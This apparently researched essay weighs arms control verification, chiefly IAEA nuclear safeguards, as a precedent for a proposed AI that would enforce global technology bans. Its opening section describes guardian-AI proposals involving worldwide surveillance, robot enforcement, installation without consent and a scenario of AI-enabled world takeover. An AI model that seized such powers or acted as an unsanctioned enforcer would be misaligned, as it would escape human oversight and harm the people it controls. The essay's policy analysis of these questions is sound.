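# Arms control verification as a precedent for an AI that enforces bans on specific technologies

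## The proposal for a limited protective AI and the regimes it resembles

Arms control verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations about weapons. International inspectors have checked nuclear material for more than sixty years and chemical plants since 1997. States have also banned biological weapons, but without appointing inspectors. Groups of exporting countries agree on which sensitive goods to license and which to refuse.

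A limited protective AI is a proposed, highly capable AI whose only mandate would be to stop anyone from building or using a fixed list of catastrophic technologies. It would otherwise leave people alone. Nobody has built one. Arms control regimes are the closest thing to a trial of the idea, since they also try to enforce worldwide bans on particular technologies.

### Where the idea comes from

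*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a detailed argument for wanting such a system. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could have confiscated all the glass, and a handful of people willing to destroy a city would have been enough to ruin many cities. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

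The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally, they have no dependable way to solve coordination problems with each other when their security is at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to confidently deny it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that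 technology is pushing the world towards such scenarios and stressed the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

Bostrom's remedy is broader than a limited protective AI. A general defence against black balls would require worldwide real-time surveillance and strong global governance, because nobody knows in advance which invention will be one. An AI with a fixed list of bans would protect only against dangers that somebody has already identified, as do other targeted measures such as background checks on staff in some biological laboratories.

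Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had sketched a machine guardian some years earlier. Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes an AI to hold off the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would begin to transform the world faster than people could follow, while humanity works out how to make that transformation go well. The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by the margin that separates people from apes. It would draw on worldwide surveillance systems, control a very large force of robots, and choose whatever actions best served an explicit set of goals. Goertzel gave it:

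- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals, and another against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years (Goertzel admits that the number is arbitrary);
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
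- a strong inhibition against actions that most people would firmly oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
- a mandate to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

Of the AI Nanny's mandates, only the one against threatening technologies resembles an arms control ban. It does not list the banned technologies, so the AI would decide what counts as a threat. The AI Nanny would also work on disease and scarcity, which gives it a far wider role than a limited protective AI.

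Goertzel argues for building an AI Nanny on the grounds that nobody can practically halt technology, that it is letting people do greater damage with less money and skill, and that governments are less and less able to monitor it. Goertzel also expects an AI Nanny to be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity, though critics reply that a safe nanny would require solving nearly all the same safety problems. The last premise is a value judgement that permanently restraining new technology would be undesirable. The later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), does also consider a nanny that holds off the Singularity for ever. Goertzel suggests that either one party could install the nanny without asking anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments could do so by cooperating more closely than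 they do now.

The physicist Max Tegmark described a more limited guardian, the "Gatekeeper", in the book *Life 3.0*. According to the summary by Conn (2017) in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, the Gatekeeper is a superintelligence that interferes only as much as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. It is a limited protective AI that enforces a single ban. Even this one ban permanently stunts technological progress in Tegmark's scenario.

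Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, proposed a less intelligent guardian instead. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, he objects that a superintelligent guardian would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to remove. His "AI police" would rely on narrow AI, meaning programs that outperform people in limited fields and get much of their ability from large amounts of data. The AI police would have instruments in every research centre capable of dangerous AI work, search for researchers and companies doing such work illegally, and watch for biological and nuclear dangers. Turchin compares this to what intelligence agencies already do, but without their blind spots.

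Turchin thinks the most likely builder of this system is the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which would gain a decisive advantage over all other states, use it to take over the world, and then set up the surveillance and the ban. Turchin does not recommend this plan, which "could be both dangerous and immoral", and would much prefer a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks. Turchin thinks even that committee would need AI police to find forbidden research.

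### Detecting and enforcing

The proposals differ in whether the AI only detects violations or also stops them. In some, it would sift the evidence, raise an alarm and leave the response to people. In others, it would also intervene itself, for instance by disabling a laboratory's equipment.

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", a thought experiment about extreme surveillance, uses AI for detection. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. When something looks suspicious, a human officer reviews the feed and decides whether to speak to the wearer, send a drone or have the police step in. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world population would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. Goertzel's AI nanny would do the enforcing itself, using robots. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions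 for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) ranks the possibilities by intelligence, from a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own to Goertzel's superhuman guardian.

Existing inspectorates are much closer to the detecting kind. The same article considers a United Nations agency for AI modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, and concludes that it would need far tighter and faster controls and the power to use force. Turchin and colleagues consider such an agency functionally equivalent to a world government whose only purpose is to contain AI.

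Others would leave enforcement to states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty against artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, that borrows from arms control agreements. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments could respond to a violation with sanctions and restrictions on assets and, if other methods failed, with narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities concerned.

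### Four regimes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not use nuclear material to make weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, were at first a condition of particular supply deals. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), they became mandatory for every member state without nuclear weapons after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Those states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognises five states that already had them. The IAEA uses its own inspectors, and in 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. A Board of Governors from 35 countries judges the results. Under the IAEA's Statute, most Board decisions need only a simple majority, so no single member can block them.

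The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), now covers 193 states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OPCW conducts routine inspections, investigates alleged violations and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. The member states elect a 41-member Executive Council, which considers doubts about a state's compliance.

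The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate or formal verification procedure, so in practice each state judges for itself whether the others comply. Members exchange information voluntarily, consult one another when they suspect a breach, and hold review conferences on topics that include new scientific developments.

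The supplier groups are informal clubs of exporting states. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. The Australia Group followed in 1985 for chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996 for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree by consensus on lists of goods that need an export licence. They have no common inspectors, and each government decides on its own exports.

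### Five steps of enforcement

Enforcing any ban takes five steps, whether people or machines carry them out: defining what the ban covers, observing the places and activities where a breach could happen, detecting signs of a breach in those observations, judging whether the signs amount to a violation, and responding.

The long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme has gone through the whole sequence. The NPT and Iran's safeguards agreement define the obligations. Through observation, the IAEA found traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared to it, and the resulting investigation dates back to 2018, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Judgement came on 12 June 2025, when the Board passed a resolution finding Iran in non-compliance (The Express Tribune, 2026). A non-compliance finding is a formal decision by a regime's governing body that a state has broken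 its obligations. Such findings are rare. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six in the history of safeguards up to that year.

The IAEA itself can do little more than that. It reports to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action, and its Statute requires it to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". In Iran's case, the Board did not vote to send its findings to the Council until September 2026, fifteen months after the non-compliance finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Russia, China and Niger voted against.

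A Security Council resolution on sanctions or force needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting no. Russia and China together could not stop the Board from reporting Iran to the Council, but either could veto new sanctions.

### What a precedent can show

Four regimes are a small sample, and many factors have influenced how each one worked. A state that never built a bomb may have feared the inspectors, or it may never have wanted a bomb, and the inspection record alone is not enough to tell which. The record also leaves out violations that nobody discovered.

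AI differs from the older weapons too. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that the NPT limits a threat that already exists, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop one from arising. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker added that the AI industry is much larger than the industries that earlier agreements restrained, which makes restraint harder. The speaker also said that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its makers along with everyone else, which ought to make restraint more attractive. The speaker used the precedents only to show that the treaty's measures are not wholly new, and did not suggest that the measures would be easy.

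The regimes can still show where enforcement fails. A more capable observer might have caught weapons programmes that inspectors missed because they had too few people, too little access or poor instruments. Better detection would have changed very little when inspectors did catch a programme but governments then disagreed about what to do.

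## Counting nuclear material at declared sites

The core of IAEA safeguards is an audit. A state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check that the material is there. The audit covers only declared sites, so finding material hidden elsewhere takes other methods.

### From the state's report to the IAEA's conclusion

Before any nuclear material arrives at a facility, the state sends the IAEA the facility's design: its layout, the form and quantity of material it will handle, and the route the material will take through the plant. The IAEA uses the design to divide the plant into areas, each with its own accounts, and to pick the points for measuring what goes in and out. Inspectors visit to confirm that the plant matches the design. These procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not cover ore in a mine.

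Once the plant is running, its operator records every receipt and shipment and takes a physical inventory, usually once a year. The state passes the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them with radiation detectors, and send small samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. Analysts evaluate the results, and every year the IAEA states its conclusions about each country. The IAEA aims for credible assurance because, as it acknowledges in its safeguards glossary, absolute assurance is impossible.

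The glossary lists several ways a state could cheat: falsifying records, using dummy fuel elements, borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection, and tampering with cameras. A state could also hide a theft within the ordinary measurement errors of a large plant, which is the hardest method for an auditor to rule out.

### How much material, and how soon

To define how large a loss matters in the audit, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for material lost in manufacturing, so it is not the same as a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

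For uranium, the amount depends on enrichment, the share of uranium-235, which is the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and fuel for power reactors is typically about 4 per cent. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more.

The audit also needs a deadline. The starting point for setting it is conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components if it had already built the facilities and tested the process. The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals, which set how quickly it aims to detect a diversion, roughly follow estimates of conversion time.

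| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

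Inspections that meet the one-month goal can still come too late for the most dangerous material. A state that took plutonium metal the day after one inspection could finish making weapon components well before the next. The goals are also based on abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once. If the state removes a little at a time, the IAEA allows a year from the start to detect it.

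### Checking a sample of the items

At most nuclear sites the material comes in pieces that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies at a reactor or sealed drums in a store. Counting does not reveal a dummy, however, and measuring every piece takes time, so inspectors measure a random sample. The usual rule for its size is:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number the state has falsified, β is the acceptable chance of missing all the falsified items, and n is the number to check. If inspectors check a fraction n/N of the items, the chance that any given falsified item goes unchecked is about 1 − n/N, and the chance that all d go unchecked is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

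In a store of 200 drums, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium, a state would have to empty ten drums to obtain 8 kg, so d is 10. If the IAEA accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing the theft, β is 0.05 and inspectors need to check about 52 drums. They need to find only one of the ten dummies to expose the theft.

The sample grows quickly when each item holds more material. If one drum held a full significant quantity, d would be 1 and inspectors would have to check 190 of the 200. The sample shrinks if the IAEA accepts a lower chance of detection. With ten falsified drums and a 50 per cent chance of detection, 14 checks are enough. The IAEA sometimes plans at that level, and its glossary gives 50 per cent as an example for checks on fresh fuel.

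The rule assumes that the operator cannot predict which items the inspectors will pick and that a measurement always exposes a falsified item. Inspectors can easily recognise an empty drum, but a drum missing 2 per cent of its contents is hard to recognise. If a state took a little from every drum, a larger sample would do little to help, because the problem is the limited precision of the instruments.

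### The material balance

Plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, have no fixed items to count. They include enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract its plutonium, and plants that make mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium. Their accounts work like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

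Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end. It should have 600 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it. It may also be stuck to the inside of the equipment or mixed into scrap that is hard to measure, or it may never have existed, because the estimate of what came in was slightly too high. The difference is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything, and it can be negative.

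The IAEA therefore has to decide how large a shortfall should raise an alarm. With a lower threshold, it can catch smaller thefts but will also accuse more honest operators. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, report that the IAEA's outside advisory group on safeguards recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95 per cent, with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent.

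Those two percentages fix the smallest loss that accountancy can reliably detect. Call the standard deviation of the balance σ (sigma); it measures the typical size of the combined measurement errors. When nothing is missing, the balance scatters around zero in a bell curve, and it exceeds 1.645σ one time in twenty. An alarm threshold of 1.645σ thus gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Now let somebody remove an amount L. The balance scatters around L instead, and it must land above the threshold nineteen times out of twenty. For that, L has to lie a further 1.645σ above the threshold:

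L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

A reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of used fuel a year takes in roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium, since the fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation (σ) is 80 kg. The smallest loss that accountancy alone would reliably detect is then about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg for a plant of this size.

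The odds of detecting smaller thefts follow from the same curve. The alarm threshold at this plant is about 132 kg. A theft of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, would set off the alarm about one time in four. A theft of 8 kg would set it off about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than no theft at all. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch an 8 kg theft with 95 per cent probability would cause a false alarm in about 94 out of 100 years without a theft. Frequent false alarms interrupt production and, as Kuperman and colleagues point out, tempt operators to ignore the alarms or switch the system off.

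Measurement would have to improve greatly to detect 8 kg at the recommended rates. σ would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium passing through the plant, whereas the expected error at a reprocessing plant was 1 per cent in both 1990 and 2001. The IAEA responded by adopting a less demanding goal for accountancy, based on what its instruments could detect at a given plant. Kuperman and colleagues object that this lowered the standard to fit the safeguards.

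Another remedy is to take inventory more often. The same plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium in a week, and a 1 per cent error on that amount would be about 1.5 kg. If this were the only error, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. Marvin Miller of MIT showed in 1990 that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt removal of 8 kg.

A proper inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because workers have to clean out the equipment first. Operators therefore have to estimate what is in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. One system used for this at Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant, had an uncertainty of 6 per cent even on fairly pure solutions. Weekly tests with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, and somebody who took 150 grams a week would have 8 kg within about a year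 without any single week looking unusual. Adding the weekly results together makes the loss easier to detect, but it also adds up the measurement errors.

### What seals and cameras add

The IAEA uses the term "containment and surveillance" for seals, cameras and similar devices. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container since the last visit. If nobody has, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. A camera over a storage pool records whether anybody has moved fuel. These devices do not measure the material. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution and cameras that film the used fuel on its way to the machine that chops it up. A thief then has to get past the seal or the camera as well as hide the loss from the accounts.

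The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, argued that anyone who looks only at the precision of the measurements will underestimate the safeguards system. It also found the contribution of the other techniques, such as cameras and seals, very difficult to quantify. Accountancy has a detection probability, but nobody has a comparable figure for a camera, let alone for accounts, seals and cameras combined. Much of a reprocessing plant is also a tangle of pipes, valves and pumps that cameras and seals cannot cover.

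### Unexplained balances at fuel plants

The cases that Kuperman and colleagues collected suggest that some plants kept less accurate records than the theory assumes, which gives some reason to doubt that the statistics are too pessimistic.

The best-known case involved plutonium stuck in equipment. At a mixed-oxide fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, which started up in 1988, powder settled inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By 1994 the plant could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator had an instrument for measuring the deposits in place, but the overall uncertainty was about 15 per cent. This meant that even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that somebody had taken enough for a bomb. It asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator refused until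 an advocacy group in Washington made the dispute public, then spent $100 million replacing the gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg, but not below one significant quantity.

A similar plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, and its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the equipment. Two weeks into a clean-up in 2009, workers had collected 22 kg, and the French authorities expected the total to reach perhaps 39 kg.

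Elsewhere the problem was estimating how much plutonium had come in. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in used fuel before dissolving it, so operators calculate it from the fuel's history in the reactor. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than calculated, a shortfall of nearly 3 per cent. A few months later it revised the shortfall to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to fragments of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so exactly.

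At Sellafield in England, a pipe in a reprocessing plant leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed. The spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The first warning came from the department that kept the material accounts, because several of the plant's leak detectors were faulty. It came many months after the one-month goal had passed, even though the plant's operator had told an IAEA symposium that its near-real-time accountancy was fully operational.

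These cases show that an innocent discrepancy can take years to resolve, even in a cooperative country with modern equipment. During those years, inspectors could not have distinguished it from a theft using the accounts alone. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, also inspected the French and British plants, and it worked to the same timeliness standard as the IAEA. Kuperman and colleagues do not allege that anyone stole plutonium in these cases, and most of the cases have plausible innocent explanations.

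The IAEA responds that accountancy is one of several safeguards measures, and its glossary lists inspections and checks on plant design separately. In a 2009 report, Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, calculated the same 80 kg uncertainty for the plant and wrote that the IAEA therefore requires "added assurance by additional measures". According to Johnson, inspectors could carry out many of these measures during random visits at short notice. A state that cannot predict the next visit has to hide a diversion continuously, which is harder than hiding it only for an annual inventory.

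This is a reasonable defence of the system, but not of the numerical goal. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the additional measures Johnson called for were still not in place in 2014. The difficulty is at least confined to a few sites. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 commercial enrichment, reprocessing and mixed-oxide plants operating worldwide, compared with the more than 1,300 places the IAEA inspects.

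### Workload and inspection effort

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. The number of field verifications has barely changed since 2023, when it was more than 3,000, while the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards have kept rising. Massimo Aparo, the IAEA's head of safeguards, expects the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

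Inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, NEI Magazine reported. That averages about eleven days for each of 1,300 locations, but inspectors divide their time very unevenly because a reprocessing plant needs far more inspection than a hospital store with a few grams of uranium.

The IAEA has been short of money for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1995 that member states had allowed the IAEA's budget no real growth since 1985, and warned that the agency could not take on new duties without doing its existing ones less well. According to an IAEA brochure, funding has not kept pace with demand.

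The IAEA can save effort by reducing routine checks at some of a country's declared plants if it has found no sign of undeclared activity anywhere in that country. The reasoning is that diverted material is of little use without a secret plant to process it. Kuperman and colleagues think this relies too heavily on the search for secret plants and ignores the possibility that a state might send the material abroad for processing.

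The gaps in the yearly conclusions have more to do with legal rights and access than with staff time. For 2024 the IAEA reached a conclusion on 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 have little or no nuclear material and still use the original text of a simplified agreement from 1974. In 2005 the Board of Governors recognised this text as a weakness in the system, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions about states that keep it. For 2025 there was a more serious gap. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several of Iran's facilities.

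### When the reports stop

Iran shows how much the audit depends on the cooperation of the state being audited. Its safeguards agreement requires it to supply accounting reports, design information and access. The IAEA stopped its inspections when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran has since provided neither a report on the damaged sites nor access to them.

Until then, the accounts had been detailed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The stock contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The report states that the IAEA can no longer provide any information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

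Satellite pictures showed regular traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but inspectors would have to go inside to learn whether it is still there. In July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of its one-month goal. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the stock had gone unverified for seventeen months.

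## Finding nuclear activity that no state declared

A state that wants a bomb can leave its declared material alone and build a separate, secret programme. Since 1991 the IAEA's Director General has reported eight states to the Board of Governors for hiding nuclear material or activities. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reconstructs each case. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, compares them in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The table combines the two accounts.

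| State | What it hid | When | Who exposed it | Non-compliance finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment, plutonium separation, weapons work | Until the 1991 Gulf War | Foreign intelligence | July 1991, 3 months after the UN ordered inspections |
| Romania | Separation of 100 milligrams of plutonium | 1985 | A successor government, April 1992 | June 1992, about 2 months later |
| North Korea | Plutonium separation | Before May 1992 | IAEA inspectors, 1992 | April 1993, 10 months after the first inspection |
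| Iran | Enrichment and a heavy water plant | Foreign offer of enrichment equipment in 1987; exposed in 2002 | An exile group, August 2002 | September 2005, 37 months later |
| Libya | Enrichment equipment, weapon design documents | More than a decade | Libya itself, December 2003 | March 2004, under 3 months later |
| Syria | A reactor under construction | Until Israel bombed it in 2007 | Israeli intelligence | June 2011, 38 months after the IAEA learned of it |
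| South Korea | Enrichment and plutonium experiments | 1979–2000 | South Korea itself, August 2004 | None |
| Egypt | Uranium, thorium and experiments with them | Over several decades, until 2003 | IAEA analysts, 2004 | None |

The cases differ greatly in scale. Iraq was trying to build a bomb, while Romania's 100 milligrams was one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity and came from a small amount of used fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The Board made its quickest findings against Romania and Libya, which had reported themselves. It took more than three years to make findings against Iran and Syria, which disputed the evidence.

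### Iraq and the question of completeness

Iraq had safeguards agreements with the IAEA while it was enriching uranium and experimenting with reprocessing at Tuwaitha, in buildings that those agreements did not cover. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) notes that the IAEA appears to have met its timeliness goals in Iraq, as it did in the other prominent cases. The United States learned of the programme shortly before the 1991 Gulf War.

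After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear programme, and gave inspectors much wider powers than they had under the safeguards agreement. Even so, they nearly missed Iraq's undeclared weapons work. According to David Kay, one of the inspectors, the report on the first inspection would have said that the team had seen everything and that the Iraqis had nothing. Before the IAEA could issue it, a second inspection found extensive undeclared weapons work. On 18 July 1991, the IAEA Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any state. Thirty-one members voted in favour, and only Iraq, which had a seat on the Board, voted against. In August, a fourth inspection found that Iraq had also separated plutonium.

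Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that the reported material was where the state said it was. After Iraq, it also had to check whether the declaration was complete, meaning that the state had reported all of its material. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) argues that the legal basis for this already existed. The model safeguards agreement of 1972 refers to material "required to be safeguarded", and a state must place all of its material under safeguards. On a narrower reading, a state could escape the ban on nuclear weapons by not reporting the uranium it used to make them.

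Completeness is much harder to establish, because inspectors have to satisfy themselves that nothing undeclared exists. In Iraq this took six years, even though the inspectors had exceptional powers. In October 1997 the IAEA reported no significant discrepancy between Iraq's latest declaration and the picture inspectors had pieced together. Jacques Baute, who later led the Iraq team, said the inspectors considered the disarmament phase finished "not because we knew everything", but because it no longer made sense to spend resources on the past. The United States pressed the IAEA to keep more questions open, because a clean report would have strengthened the case for lifting sanctions.

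### How inspectors caught North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months. The agreement did not enter into force until April 1992, and many governments assumed that North Korea was using the delay for work it did not want inspectors to see. North Korea submitted its declaration on 4 May, ahead of schedule, and inspectors made their first visit between 25 May and 7 June.

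The declaration included some plutonium, and the IAEA analysed it. Plutonium from a reactor contains a small amount of the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which sets a clock to zero. From then on americium builds up again at a known rate. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since separation is roughly:

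t ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + R) years

A ratio of 0.05 means somebody separated the plutonium about one year ago, 0.10 means about two years, and 0.16 about three. If a state claims to have reprocessed fuel only once, all its plutonium should give the same date.

Another isotope, plutonium-240, provides a second check. Its share of the plutonium rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Reprocessing leaves traces of plutonium in the waste, and these should have the same mix of isotopes as the plutonium separated from that batch of fuel. If the two mixes differ, there must be more plutonium or more waste somewhere.

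By February 1993 the IAEA had evidence that North Korea's declaration was wrong about the source, amount and type of its plutonium. North Korea had carried out at least one round of reprocessing before the one it declared.

Inspectors could not tell from the analysis how much plutonium was missing, because a sample has the same isotopes whether it comes from a few grams or several kilograms. They could have made a better estimate from the waste, but suspected that North Korea was hiding some of it at two sites in its Yongbyon nuclear complex. Hans Blix, then the Director General of the IAEA, told the chief inspector there to ask the North Koreans to declare the sites. In December, Blix asked for "visits", a deliberately mild word. North Korea refused access in February 1993, and then refused a formal request for a special inspection, which would have let the IAEA go beyond its routine inspections.

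Blix took the matter to a closed Board meeting on 22 February, where members saw American satellite pictures of a trench running from the reprocessing building to an underground waste tank. Nobody had shown the Board intelligence from a member state before. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had reservations about demanding a special inspection, but the Board approved the demand unanimously. North Korea still refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found the country in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2 (China and Libya), with four abstentions.

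The IAEA used ordinary inspections and laboratory work to catch North Korea's false declaration within months of receiving it, but never established how much plutonium the country had hidden.

### The Additional Protocol

In North Korea, inspectors could start from plutonium that the state had declared. To find a site that a state has left out of its declaration, they need information from elsewhere. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement the IAEA published in 1997, gives the agency more information and access for this purpose. A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle from mining to waste, on research that involves no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit many more places. By 2012, 115 of the 181 states with safeguards agreements had brought the protocol into force, according to Roberts.

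South Korea offers the best evidence that the protocol works. While preparing its first declaration under the protocol in 2004, it reported that scientists at a state research institute had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors then learned of older experiments, including work on plutonium separation.

UNIDIR points out that none of the eight states had the protocol in force at the time of its breaches. This may reflect who signs as much as how well the protocol works, because a state with something to hide can decline to sign. As of 2020, Egypt and Syria had not concluded an additional protocol. A state can also stop applying the protocol. Iran applied it provisionally from late 2003, which revealed much new information, and stopped when the Board referred its case to the Security Council in 2006.

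Roberts worries that the protocol's extra data and samples strain the IAEA's already tight budget, pushing it to cut inspections in states it has come to trust. A patient government could accept the protocol, earn that trust and then cheat.

### Environmental sampling and special inspections

Work with nuclear material scatters microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths or collect soil, and laboratories search the samples for uranium or plutonium particles. The isotopes in a particle can reveal whether somebody enriched the uranium, even long after the equipment was removed.

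In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert, and in April 2008 the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor nearing operation. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had tried to remove the evidence by razing the site and putting up a new building. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, and refused to show inspectors the debris or any documents about the destroyed building.

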